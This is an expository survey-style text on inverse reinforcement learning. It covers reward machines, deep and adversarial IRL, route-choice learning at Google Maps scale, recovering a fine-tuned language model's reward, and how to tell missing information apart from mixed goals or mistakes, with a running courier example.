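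The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the horizon. With ten states, two actions and five steps, there may be up to 20⁵, or 3.2 million. Rounding the rewards to multiples of 0.05 reduces this to about 100. Even so, finding a utility within ε of the feasible set takes a number of expert trajectories per environment of order

N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴

up to logarithmic factors, for N environments and a utility whose slope is at most L. Halving ε multiplies the requirement by 16. Checking a single proposed utility is cheaper, at N²H²/ε². The learner must also be able to sample transitions from any state and action, as in a simulator.

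In a proof-of-concept study published in final form in 2025, Lazzati and Metelli tested the model on people by asking 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step task with money as the reward. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned. This is evidence against a policy based on the current state alone, but the questions listed different amounts of past earnings, which may have encouraged people to treat them as relevant. The answers also don't establish that the ten maximized any expected utility. TRACTOR-UL converged fastest on these data with very large step sizes, which Lazzati and Metelli attribute to the many utilities that fit behavior in a single environment.

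### Rewards that depend on earlier events

Adding the last few states to the current one, as SWIRL did for mice, quickly multiplies the number of states. This history is still too short if the courier collected the parcel ten steps ago.

A reward machine records only the part of history that affects the reward. It is an automaton with a few internal states that change when certain events occur, and each internal state has its own reward function. The courier's machine needs two internal states, "no parcel yet" and "parcel collected". Collecting the parcel moves the machine from the first to the second, and reaching the door earns a reward only in the second. With 100 locations, this gives 200 combined states. In the terms of the previous section, the courier has one history-dependent reward instead of two intentions, and a definite event causes the switch between reward functions.

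Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn the machine from demonstrations. Their method, SMIRL, first searches for an automaton that makes the next event as predictable as possible. It minimises

Σ ln |N(u,l)|

over all steps of the demonstrations, where N(u,l) is the set of events that ever follow event l when the machine is in state u. Without memory, the courier may go from the junction to either the post room or the door, so each visit to the junction adds ln 2, or 0.69. A machine that remembers the parcel leaves only one possibility each time and adds nothing. SMIRL then attaches the machine's state to every step and runs maximum entropy IRL, with a separate set of linear weights for each machine state.

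On a grid that represents an office, SMIRL learned to deliver coffee, mail or both, and to patrol four places in order. Abbeel and Ng's method and ordinary maximum entropy IRL failed on all four tasks. They had no memory, so they could not have represented these rewards however much data they had. For the combined delivery, SMIRL's machine had six states, although four would have been enough. One of its transitions depended on passing a place that happened to be on the expert's route to the coffee but was not part of the task.

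With 16 demonstrations, SMIRL also learned three of four tasks for a simulated robot arm that touches coloured balls in a given order. The fourth task combined the rules of the other three and needed a machine with seven states. SMIRL did worse on it than methods without memory, and Saqur and colleagues suspect that the search settled on a wrong machine. A machine with seven states and five kinds of event has about 4 × 10²⁹ possible sets of transitions, even if only one event can occur at a time.

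SMIRL also needs a limit on the number of machine states and a labelling function that reports each relevant event. If the function leaves out a relevant event, such as collecting a parcel, the search cannot find the right machine. PRISM, the 2026 method for switching intentions, needs no list of events because a recurrent network learns what to remember, but its memory is harder to interpret than an automaton with named events.

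## Reward functions represented by neural networks

A neural network can learn its own features from a description of the state, so nobody has to list combinations such as "wet and loaded" beforehand. It passes the description through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights in every layer. A single unit is enough for the courier who minds a wet floor only when carrying a parcel:

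h = max(0, wet + loaded − 1)

The unit outputs 1 when both features are 1, and 0 otherwise, so the reward is −2h. The learner must find such units from the demonstrations.

### The deep maximum entropy gradient

Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the maximum entropy likelihood and replaced only the linear reward. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and a trajectory ζ visits state s a total of n_ζ(s) times. Its log-probability is then

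ln P(ζ) = Σ n_ζ(s) r(s) − ln Z, summed over the states s

Averaging this over the demonstrations gives the log-likelihood L. Its derivative with respect to the reward of a single state is

∂L/∂r(s) = μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]

where μ_D(s) is the average number of visits to s in the demonstrations and E[μ(s)] is the number that the current reward predicts. The rewards depend on the network's weights θ, so the chain rule gives

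∂L/∂θ = Σ ( μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)] ) · ∂r(s;θ)/∂θ

Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, computes the last factor. For a linear reward, this factor is the feature vector, and the formula becomes the difference in feature expectations from Ziebart and colleagues.

The courier is loaded on half of all trips, and the long, dry corridor then has a known penalty of 1. Suppose the reward for wetness is v·h, with v starting at 0. The model then predicts that 37 per cent of all trips are loaded trips through the wet corridor, but the true share is 13 per cent. Because h is zero in every other case, the gradient for v is the true share minus the predicted share, about −0.23. The search lowers v until it reaches −2, where the two shares are equal.

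Before each weight update, the learner must find E[μ] by running the network on all states, solving the soft Bellman equations for the resulting rewards, and propagating the policy through the dynamics to compute its expected visits. The likelihood is also no longer guaranteed to have a single peak, because the weights of different layers multiply each other.

Wulfmeier and colleagues first tested a network with two hidden layers on the 32 × 32 objectworld, where 30 per cent of the demonstrated actions were random. It matched GPIRL, the Gaussian-process method, but needed more demonstrations. It also overfitted slightly more when they added irrelevant colours.

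The second test, binaryworld, favours the network. Each cell is red or blue, and its reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A single cell's colour therefore gives little information about the reward. Two neighbourhoods that differ in one cell can have opposite rewards, so a kernel that gives similar states similar rewards fits poorly. A method based on conjunctions might need a separate conjunction for each of the 512 possible neighbourhoods. The network learned this reward from fewer demonstrations than GPIRL and also did better on new maps. A version with convolutional layers, which combine information from adjacent cells, learned from the raw map without neighbourhood features. It needed more data but performed nearly as well.

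### Guided cost learning

Solving the decision problem at every update is feasible on a grid of 1,024 cells. For a robot arm with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics, it is not. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replace the exact calculation with sampled trajectories. In terms of rewards, which are negative costs, they estimate

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(r(τ_j)) / q(τ_j), summed over M sampled trajectories τ_j

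where q is the distribution that produced the samples. The gradient becomes the average gradient of the reward along the demonstrations minus a weighted average along the samples, with weights proportional to exp(r(τ_j))/q(τ_j).

Relative entropy IRL reweights trajectories in a similar way but draws them all from a fixed distribution, which is a weakness in long tasks. Suppose a courier passes 20 independent junctions and takes the better turn at each with probability 0.8. If a visitor turns at random, the trajectories' weights are so uneven that 1,000 of them provide about as much information as two drawn from the courier's own distribution. If the visitor takes the better turn with probability 0.75, 1,000 trajectories provide about as much as 770 of the courier's.

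Guided cost learning therefore improves the sampling policy while it learns the reward. In each round, the robot records a few trajectories with its current controller, and the learner updates the reward using all the samples collected so far. It then improves the controller for the new reward, but limits how much the controller can change. Each round moves only part of the way towards the best policy, whereas earlier methods find the best policy for each reward. Finn and colleagues also add demonstrations to the samples, because otherwise the objective has no upper limit when batches are small. A small batch may contain no evidence against raising the reward of everything that resembles a demonstration.

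Two penalties regularize the network. One discourages abrupt changes in the rate at which the reward rises or falls along a trajectory. The other, for tasks that end at a goal, encourages the reward to rise steadily along each demonstration.

The method learned harder tasks than earlier sample-based methods could in simulated navigation, reaching and peg insertion. Giving those earlier methods more samples generally did not help, because every sample came from the same distribution. Finn and colleagues also used 25 to 30 human demonstrations to teach a real robot to put a plate in a rack and to pour almonds into a cup. A reward they wrote by hand for the plate task made the robot use so much force that it cracked a plate.

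| Method | Plate in rack | Pouring almonds |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy IRL with a neural network | 0% | 10% |
| Guided cost learning, policy trained alongside the reward | 100% | 84.7% |
| Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward | 100% | 34% |

Pouring never succeeded when a linear function of the state replaced the network. The bottom row tests the reward itself, and for pouring, the learned reward generalized poorly to new cup positions. Finn and colleagues conclude that on complex tasks the learned reward explains the demonstrations only locally. They suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward, but this is imitation learning and gives up the main reason for learning a reward.

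### Adversarial IRL

In a separate theoretical paper of 2016, Finn and colleagues recast guided cost learning as a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces examples and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Here the policy produces trajectories and the expert's demonstrations are the real ones. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that judging whole trajectories made training too erratic. Their method, AIRL, judges single steps:

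D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) )

D is the estimated probability that the step came from the expert, π is the learner's current policy, and f is a neural network. Training alternates between improving D as a classifier and improving π with the reward

ln D − ln(1 − D) = f(s,a) − ln π(a|s)

Suppose the learner takes each corridor half of the time, while the courier takes the dry one 80 per cent of the time and the wet one 20 per cent. For the best discriminator, exp f equals the courier's probability of taking each corridor, so D is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62 per cent, for a dry trip and 29 per cent for a wet one. The learner receives a reward of 0.47 for a dry trip and −0.92 for a wet one, so it shifts towards the dry corridor. Once it takes the dry corridor 80 per cent of the time, D is one half for both corridors and the reward for the policy is zero.

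A discriminator that always outputs one half contains no information about what the expert wants. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an unrestricted discriminator, therefore yields a policy but no usable reward. AIRL keeps f, which converges to ln π_E(a|s). This equals the advantage, the value of an action minus the value of the state, and it depends on the dynamics of the training environment. The advantage rewards the courier for turning towards the dry corridor, and would still reward that turn after someone moved the corridor.

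To separate the reward from the dynamics, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. The network h can represent the expected future value, so g can represent the reward alone. Gleave and Toyer point out that f still needs the action or the next state as an input even when the true reward depends only on the state, because the advantage differs between actions.

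If the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and the environment is decomposable, then at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the true value function plus a constant. An environment is decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

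Suppose the courier goes from the junction through one of two corridors to the door, then straight back to the junction. The two corridors are linked, because the junction leads to both, but the door is linked to neither. At a discount factor of 0.9, the learner could add 1 to the reward of both corridors and subtract 1.11 at the door. These changes cancel on every lap, so the demonstrations cannot rule them out. If the courier can also stay in place for a step, all the states become linked. The demonstrations would then reveal the extra reward, because a courier who had it would linger in the corridors.

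### Transfer tests and later criticism

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and four actions. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and the policy trained on it was optimal after the dynamics changed. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and the policy trained on it did little better than random actions under the new dynamics.

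In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after the opening in the wall had moved to the other side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. In a third test, the learner trained on a simulated four-legged robot that could run forwards, then had to control one whose two front legs were shrunken and disabled. AIRL's reward produced a new gait, a crawl on the hind legs, and scored 130.3. A policy copied by GAIL scored −58.8, and the trajectory-based adversarial method scored about −44. Training directly on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice AIRL's score.

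The state-only restriction can also lower performance in the original environment. On the HalfCheetah robot, AIRL scored 1,840 without the restriction and 892 with it, while the expert scored 1,811. A reward for moving efficiently, for example, depends on actions, so a state-only g cannot represent it.

Several researchers later reported poor transfer with AIRL, even after replacing its policy training with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old data and needs fewer samples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the replacement. Soft actor-critic adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward, and they prove that the learned reward then contains an extra term,

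γα E[ ln π(a′|s′) ]

where α is the size of the bonus. The term depends on the policy and so on the original dynamics. It arises because their theorem pairs this learner with an expert who maximizes reward alone. For an expert who follows the soft Bellman equations at the same temperature, as Fu and colleagues' theory assumes, it cancels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that uses only fresh data, and switching to soft actor-critic in the new environment.

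They also replace decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. This condition is not sufficient. The courier's loop of junction, two corridors and door satisfies it, with four states and rank 3, but the rewards with and without the extra 1 in the corridors produce the same behaviour. The proof averages over the expert's actions, which removes the comparison between actions that makes choices informative. The condition of Rolland and colleagues keeps a separate matrix for each action.

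The example of a decomposable environment that fails the rank test has a state that leads to itself and to two dead ends with probability one third each. If the three outcomes are three actions, the expert's choices identify a state-only reward up to a constant. If they are chance outcomes of one action, the expert makes no choice and reveals nothing about the reward. The matrix P is the same in both cases. The example still shows that decomposability is not enough to identify the reward when the dynamics are random.

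Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large environments almost always pass the rank test. They treat P as unknown and place a uniform prior on each row of probabilities. All but one of the singular values of P − I then lie close to 1, so the rank is |S| − 1 with high probability. Under this prior, any state can lead to almost any other in one step, whereas a courier or a robot moves only to nearby places. The analysis does also allow for some known obstacles. They conclude that variance in the policy training causes the poor transfer, and report that their combination of two algorithms improves it significantly. This improvement is evidence about the algorithms and does not change Fu and colleagues' theoretical conditions for AIRL to identify the reward.

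Other variants alter the shaping term or the policy. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the potential measures empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. *oIRL* (2020) learns separate rewards for options, which are actions that last several steps, and reports transfer on complex tasks.

Other methods avoid adversarial training between a policy and a discriminator. f-IRL (Ni et al., 2020) derives an exact gradient for matching the learner's distribution of visited states to the expert's, and uses it to train a reward that depends only on the state. BC-IRL (Szot et al., 2023) trains a policy on the current reward, measures how well that policy reproduces the demonstrated actions, and adjusts the reward to improve the match. Offline methods such as those in Islam's 2026 thesis also avoid adversarial training,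 by matching the expert's recorded behaviour directly.

### Route choice in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues' *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) was the largest published application of IRL to real behaviour when it appeared. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are turns. The training data were 110 million routes that people had driven while using navigation, with another 10 million for validation.

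A company that plans routes can benefit from learning a reward instead of a policy, because a policy needs separate instructions for every destination, while the same reward for each turn works for all of them. The company can compute the rewards once, store them, and find the best route to any destination with a fast search algorithm.

Maximum entropy IRL considers every possible path to the destination, which is slow on a large road network. Barnes and colleagues' method, RHIP, uses the soft, random policy for the first H steps away from the demonstrated route and assumes the single best path after that. It reduces to maximum margin planning when H = 0, to a form of Bayesian IRL when H = 1, and to maximum entropy IRL when H is unlimited. H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people also weigh nearby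 alternatives carefully and approximate the rest.

To make training feasible, they divided the world into regions with separate reward models and merged road segments that offer no choice of route. Training the final worldwide model still took 1.4 years of GPU time, spread over many machines. The table gives the share of trips in nine test cities where the predicted route exactly matched the actual one. The parameter counts are for the worldwide models.

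| Reward model | Parameters | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| RHIP, linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| RHIP, neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| RHIP, one parameter for each edge of the road graph | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| RHIP, neural network plus edge parameters | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The combined model raised the worldwide share of exact matches for driving from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative improvement of 15.9 per cent. Barnes and colleagues also report a relative improvement of 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers, for which worldwide data were not available.

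Most of the improvement comes from the edge parameters. The neural network alone beats the linear reward by less than one percentage point, and RHIP improves on the best earlier IRL methods by only a few tenths of a point. An edge parameter can record that drivers avoid a particular turn, but it gives no information about a road that nobody in the data has used. Without the network, the edge model also assigns far lower likelihood to the routes people took, even when its best route is right.

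The regional models also predicted less well outside their own regions, so some of what they learned was specific to those regions. Because the trips come from people using navigation, some drivers may have followed the app's route. A learner would then attribute the app's earlier preferences to the drivers.

### Uncertainty over network rewards

The deep version of Bayesian IRL that Barnes and colleagues tested returns a single network, as do the other methods in this section. A fully Bayesian learner keeps a distribution over the weights θ. PolicyWalk's random walk is impractical with thousands of weights, so such a learner can use variational inference, which Chan and van der Schaar brought to Bayesian IRL in 2021. It chooses a simple family of distributions q, such as independent Gaussians, and maximizes

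E_q[ ln P(D|θ) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term favours weights that explain the demonstrations D. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. An approximation that takes less computation is to train several networks from different random starts and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

Ten such networks might all assign the courier's dry corridor a reward about 1.39 higher than the wet one's. If no courier has ever used the staircase, their rewards for it may range from 6 below the dry corridor's to 6 above. A robot that follows one network has a good chance of taking the stairs. Using the lowest of the ten values keeps the robot in the corridors, even if the courier would have liked the staircase.

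A learner that plans with the mean reward, as Ramachandran and Amir suggest, has to average the networks' outputs, not their weights. Suppose two networks both compute the courier's reward of −2 for being wet and loaded, one with its first hidden unit and the other with its second, and all other weights are zero. Averaging the weights halves both the input to each unit and the unit's effect on the output, so each unit contributes −0.5 and the merged network gives −1 instead of −2.

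Disagreement between networks is only a rough guide to uncertainty about the reward. If all the networks are built on the same assumption, such as that the reward depends on the floor and not on the cargo, they can agree and all be wrong. The variational family can also be too narrow to cover the rewards that fit the data. The approximation is then overconfident, for example if it gives a narrow range for the common level of the two corridors.

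### Inferring what a language model was trained to do

A language model is an unusually convenient test case for IRL. Its state is the text so far, each action adds a piece of text, and the dynamics are known exactly. A learner with access to the model can read its action probabilities directly instead of estimating them from trajectories. If developers fine-tuned the model with a reward they chose, they can also compare the learned reward with the true one.

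Fine-tuning commonly rewards good replies while penalizing departures from an original model π₀. For a reply y to a prompt x, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms gives

r(x,y) = β ln( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Suppose fine-tuning has raised the probability of a polite reply from 20 to 60 per cent and lowered the probability of a rude one from 10 to 1 per cent. At β = 0.1, the polite reply's reward exceeds the rude one's by 0.1 × (ln 3 + ln 10), or 0.34. A learner without the original model would use only the final probabilities and get 0.41, because it would count the original model's tendency to produce polite replies as part of the reward.

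The last term of the equation depends only on the prompt, so the learner cannot tell from behaviour whether a reply to one prompt earned more than a reply to a different prompt. The level of the courier's two corridors is ambiguous in the same way. The formula also holds only if fine-tuning reached the best policy. If it stopped early, the learner underestimates the differences in reward. Without access to the probabilities, the learner has to estimate them from samples. A reply with a probability of 1 per cent appears about once in 100 samples, so the samples give the least information about the replies that fine-tuning suppressed most strongly.

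A strict test compares the learned reward with the one used in fine-tuning, on prompts that the learner has not seen. Agreement with human judgements of the replies is weaker evidence. A learned reward can agree with people because politeness is easy to recognize, yet omit an oddity that an auditor would be looking for in the true reward, such as a bonus for length. Training a second model on the learned reward and comparing its behaviour with the first model's has the same limitation, because two rewards can produce the same behaviour on familiar prompts but differ on others.

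### Rewards beyond the demonstrations

A linear reward extends to new states through its features, but a flexible network can give new states almost any reward, since the likelihood constrains only states that the expert or the current policy visits. Maximizing total reward then leads a planner to states where the network overestimates the reward.

Training partly corrects this. If the policy starts to climb an unused staircase because its reward is high, the predicted visits E[μ] exceed the expert's visits, and the next update lowers the reward. This correction stops when training ends, so a policy later optimized for the finished reward in a new building may exploit another error, with no comparison to demonstrations to correct it. This would explain the gap between 84.7 and 34 per cent in the pouring task. Finn and colleagues' remedy is to continue learning the reward while training the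 policy for each new situation, which requires keeping the original demonstrations.

Records of failure can also supply the missing evidence. Islam's method CCHAL learns from both successful and unsuccessful cases in hospital or tutoring records. It estimates how much each decision contributed to the outcome and uses the Bradley–Terry model to train the reward to rank expert behaviour above the failures. On three sets of clinical records and one of student data, it outperformed methods without this contrast, including Islam's earlier one. Islam's earlier work had shown that adding poor demonstrations without ranking them makes the result worse. The ranking provides no evidence about states that appear in neither the successes nor the failures, so those states still require a penalty for uncertainty, as in the offline methods described earlier.

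Training can be unstable for several reasons. In adversarial training, the discriminator can memorize the demonstrations and then reject everything the policy does, which leaves the policy without guidance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by updating the policy several times after each discriminator update. IQ-Learn avoids alternating between policy and discriminator updates by learning a single value function.

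Maximum entropy IRL can also become unstable without an opponent. Barnes and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the training loss when rewards came close to zero. The model sums over all paths to the destination, including those with loops. If a driver can circle either of two blocks at a reward of −1 per lap, each further lap multiplies the total weight of the paths by 2e⁻¹, or 0.74, so the sum is finite. At −0.5 per lap the factor is 1.21, so the sum is infinite. Barnes and colleagues avoided infinite sums by choosing starting values and learning rates carefully, and they cannot occur in RHIP with a finite H.

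### Rewards that people can read

Nobody can tell what a neural network with 144,000 weights rewards by looking at the weights. The designer can only test it on examples, which may leave out the case that matters. The edge parameters in Google Maps are easier to inspect because each belongs to a road segment. In Nottingham, the map data listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model had learned a large positive correction for that segment, which compensated for the error. An engineer who sees the correction can fix the map.

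Another approach is to write the reward as a computer program. The courier's program would return −2 if the floor is wet and the courier is carrying a parcel, and 0 otherwise. A language model can propose such programs from a description of the task and some demonstrations. The learner keeps the programs that score the expert's trajectories above other trajectories, and prompts the model for variations on them. A program can use loops, counts and memory, so it can also express the history-dependent rewards of a reward machine. However, the search cannot use gradients and has to evaluate each candidate separately.

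When a reward function is written as a program, a person can check whether its conditions make sense and can delete a line that awards points for passing a particular door. But the program depends on labels such as "wet" or "loaded", and if a neural network produces them from a camera image, a person cannot read that part of the reward. Writing the reward as code also does not identify which of the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour is the expert's own.

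## Missing information, mixed goals and mistakes as rival explanations

A method that corrects for one failed assumption usually relies on the others, but different failures can produce the same data. The courier data contain 80 trips through the long, dry corridor and 20 through the short, wet one, and at least four explanations fit them. In each explanation, the extra length reduces the reward by 1.

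Under random choice, a wet floor lowers the reward by 2.39, so the long corridor is better by 1.39 and every courier takes it on 80 per cent of trips. Under mixed goals, 80 per cent of the couriers always avoid water and the rest do not mind it. Under missing information, every courier avoids water, but the short corridor was dry on 20 per cent of days and nobody recorded this. Under mistaken belief, the couriers choose with the same randomness but care about falls instead of wet shoes. A fall lowers the reward by 11.9, and they think 20 per cent of crossings end in a fall when 10 per cent do.

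The explanations make different predictions about further observations:

| Explanation | Long trips after draining | Same courier, two days: same corridor | Two couriers, same day: same corridor | Floor on the short trips | Long trips after a sign gives the true risk of slipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27% | 68% | 68% | Wet | 80% |
| Mixed goals | 0% | 100% | 68% | Wet | 80% |
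| Missing information | 0% | 68% | 100% | Dry | 80% |
| Mistaken belief | 27% | 68% | 68% | Wet | 55% |

Watching the same courier repeatedly separates mixed goals from the other three explanations. Recording the floor separates missing information from the rest, and so does watching several couriers on the same day, which requires no sensor. If two couriers chose at random, the probability that their corridors would match on ten days in a row would be only 2 per cent. Only the sign separates random choice from mistaken belief, unless the courier learns from experience. In that case, the share of long trips would drift from 80 towards 55 per cent, which could also reveal the mistake.

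Draining the corridor cannot separate mixed goals from missing information, and its predicted effects depend on further assumptions. If the cautious couriers enjoy the longer walk and do not mind water, draining changes nothing. If the couriers with the mistaken belief do not trust the drain, they also keep taking the long corridor on up to 80 per cent of trips.

The timing of the trips can also mislead. If the floor stays wet or dry for several days at a time, each courier makes several long trips in a row, then several short ones. A model in which the courier's intentions switch would fit this pattern well, but it would attribute two goals to a courier who has one.

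Some versions of random choice and missing information cannot be separated even by draining. The economists' model of dynamic discrete choice, which Rawat and Rust survey, shows why. Suppose the courier always takes the better corridor, but each corridor's value includes a private component ε that changes independently from trip to trip, such as a colleague the courier wants to meet. If ε follows a Gumbel distribution with scale 1, then

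P(Q_dry + ε_dry ≥ Q_wet + ε_wet) = exp(Q_dry) / (exp(Q_dry) + exp(Q_wet))

This is the Boltzmann policy at temperature 1. A courier who never makes a mistake therefore produces the same 80–20 split as one who chooses at random according to this policy, and the same 27 per cent after draining. Only a record of the courier's private reasons could tell them apart. Rawat and Rust cite a derivation by Matějka and McKay in which the same formula describes people who must spend effort to learn about their options.

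### The smallest change that makes the actions look optimal

In medicine, the choice between these explanations affects how researchers judge doctors. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two treatments, A for patients with low blood pressure and B for those with high blood pressure. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure and the dataset omits blood pressure, a researcher using ordinary IRL would conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. Someone who trusts the doctors more than the dataset would conclude that the dataset lacks a variable.

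Benac and colleagues take the second view and ask how much information would have to be missing. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL (MP-IRL), gives each trajectory n its own adjustment z_n to a shared reward. It minimizes the total adjustment Σ‖z_n‖ while keeping the recorded actions within a chosen distance of optimal. With all adjustments at zero, this is ordinary IRL. Without a limit on its size, z_n could encode every action in the trajectory and fit the data perfectly without explaining it.

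The size of z_n means nothing until the method fixes its scale. If the reward contained a product φz_n with a free weight φ, the learner could halve every z_n, double φ and leave the reward unchanged. MP-IRL therefore adds the adjustment directly to the reward:

r_n(x,a) = r̄(x,a) + Σ κ(x,μ_k) z_{n,k,a}, summed over k

Here x is the recorded part of the state, r̄ is a neural network shared by all trajectories, and κ is a bump function that equals 1 at a centre μ_k and decreases as x moves away from it. Each coefficient raises or lowers the reward of one action in one region, and the size of z_n is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

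The temperature also affects the size of the adjustment. Suppose MP-IRL treats each of the courier's 100 trips as a trajectory and has to make every recorded choice 95 per cent probable. At a temperature of 1, a short trip needs an adjustment of 4.33, of which 1.39 cancels the long corridor's advantage and 2.94 favours the short one. At a temperature of 0.3, the value Benac and colleagues use throughout, it needs 1.30.

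Training has two phases. In the first, all adjustments are zero and the method fits the shared reward and a value function to the recorded actions. A penalty keeps the two consistent with the soft Bellman equations on the recorded transitions. The second phase freezes the shared reward and fits the adjustments, with a penalty on their size. The value function can still change, but another penalty keeps it close to its first-phase version wherever the adjustments are zero. Without that penalty, the value function could learn to copy the actions directly, and the estimated adjustments would be too small.

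Benac and colleagues tested MP-IRL on simulated navigation, simulated chemotherapy and records of patients with low blood pressure in intensive care. In navigation, the learner sees only the position, while hidden variables determine whether the expert turns left or right at certain places. The accuracies for navigation cover only those places:

| Task | Hidden or recorded information | Accuracy, ordinary IRL | Accuracy, MP-IRL | Average size of adjustment |
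|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One turn, one hidden variable | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | Two turns, one hidden variable | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two turns, two hidden variables | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | All but the least predictive feature recorded | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy | Time and two tissue measurements recorded | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
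| Chemotherapy | Only time recorded | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All 15 features recorded | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive features recorded | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Only time recorded | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In navigation, the size depends on the number of independent hidden variables, not the number of turns. When plotted, the adjustments form two groups with one hidden variable and four with two. In the chemotherapy task, the largest adjustments fall in the months where ordinary IRL predicts badly. Adding weakly predictive features to the intensive-care data barely changes the size, which is expected if those features contain little that matters to the decision.

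The high accuracies measure fit rather than prediction, because MP-IRL fits each patient's adjustment to that patient's own treatments and has no adjustment for a new patient. The intensive-care data contain 1,684 stays and about 100,000 steps, or 59 per stay, while the model has 120 coefficients per stay (30 centres times four possible treatments). The penalty keeps most of them small, but a model this flexible could also fit disagreements between doctors or plain errors. Benac and colleagues compare their 90 per cent with 50 to 60 per cent for earlier methods on the same task. If the earlier methods had no such coefficients, the difference is weak evidence about which model explains the decisions better.

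In the courier's case, the average adjustment is 2.1 per trip whichever of the four explanations is true, because all four produce the same 100 trips. MP-IRL assumes that the couriers are experts, so it would attribute the whole 2.1 to missing information. It would not show whether the missing variable was the floor, a dog or the courier's mood. Benac and colleagues state that the method measures how much information might be missing but does not recover that information. The shared reward is also still the one that ordinary IRL fitted to the incomplete record.

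Grouping trips by courier would change the result. A courier who always takes the same corridor needs one adjustment for all ten trips. But an adjustment that depends only on position cannot explain a courier who switches corridors with the weather, because it cannot make both corridors optimal at the same junction. The state would have to include time, as it does in the two medical tasks.

Benac and colleagues suggest using the size to decide how much to trust a dataset. Comparisons are safest when the recorded features stay the same, because adding features also changes the distances between states, and so the reach of each bump. The researchers acknowledge that the bumps become hard to learn when there are many features.

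### When a hidden variable still permits imitation

Unlike MP-IRL, causal methods require a description of how the missing variable works, but they can establish whether imitation is possible. They start from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A hidden variable that affects both the expert's action and the outcome is called an unobserved confounder.

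Suppose missing information is the true explanation for the courier's trips. A robot that takes the long corridor on a random 80 per cent of days uses each route as often as the courier, but it gets wet on 16 per cent of days and makes an unnecessary detour on another 16 per cent, while the courier does neither. If the caretaker puts out a sign whenever the floor is wet, the courier looks only at the sign, and the learner has a record of the sign, then the robot can copy the courier's response to it and do equally well, even though nobody recorded the state of the floor.

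Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim generalized this distinction in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2020). According to *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), their method takes a causal diagram, a set of possible policies and the distribution of the recorded data, and uses a complete graphical criterion to determine whether imitation is feasible. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim extended the approach to sequences of actions in 2021. For each action, the learner needs a set of recorded variables that blocks every non-causal path between the action and the outcome. To check this, the learner deletes the arrows that leave the action, lets later actions follow its own policy, and tests whether the action and the outcome are independent given the set.

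Using more of the recorded variables does not always improve imitation. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, consider a four-legged robot in a maze. The expert knows which way the robot faces, but the learner has only a compass that wind disturbs. The wind also makes the goal harder to reach. In the demonstrations, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, but a learner that uses it may run into walls when the wind changes. The paper's criterion for selecting variables therefore excludes the compass and keeps position, joint angles and velocities. The missing orientation still prevents a perfect guarantee, but Tagor and colleagues argue that the remaining variables contain enough information for a good approximation.

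*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended this work from copying actions to IRL, with new graphical conditions for learning a policy despite hidden confounders. Its Causal GAIL algorithm works like ordinary GAIL but compares the learner with the expert only on the variables that these conditions select. If a suitable set of variables exists, an IRL algorithm can treat it as the state, but the learned reward is still ambiguous in all the usual ways.

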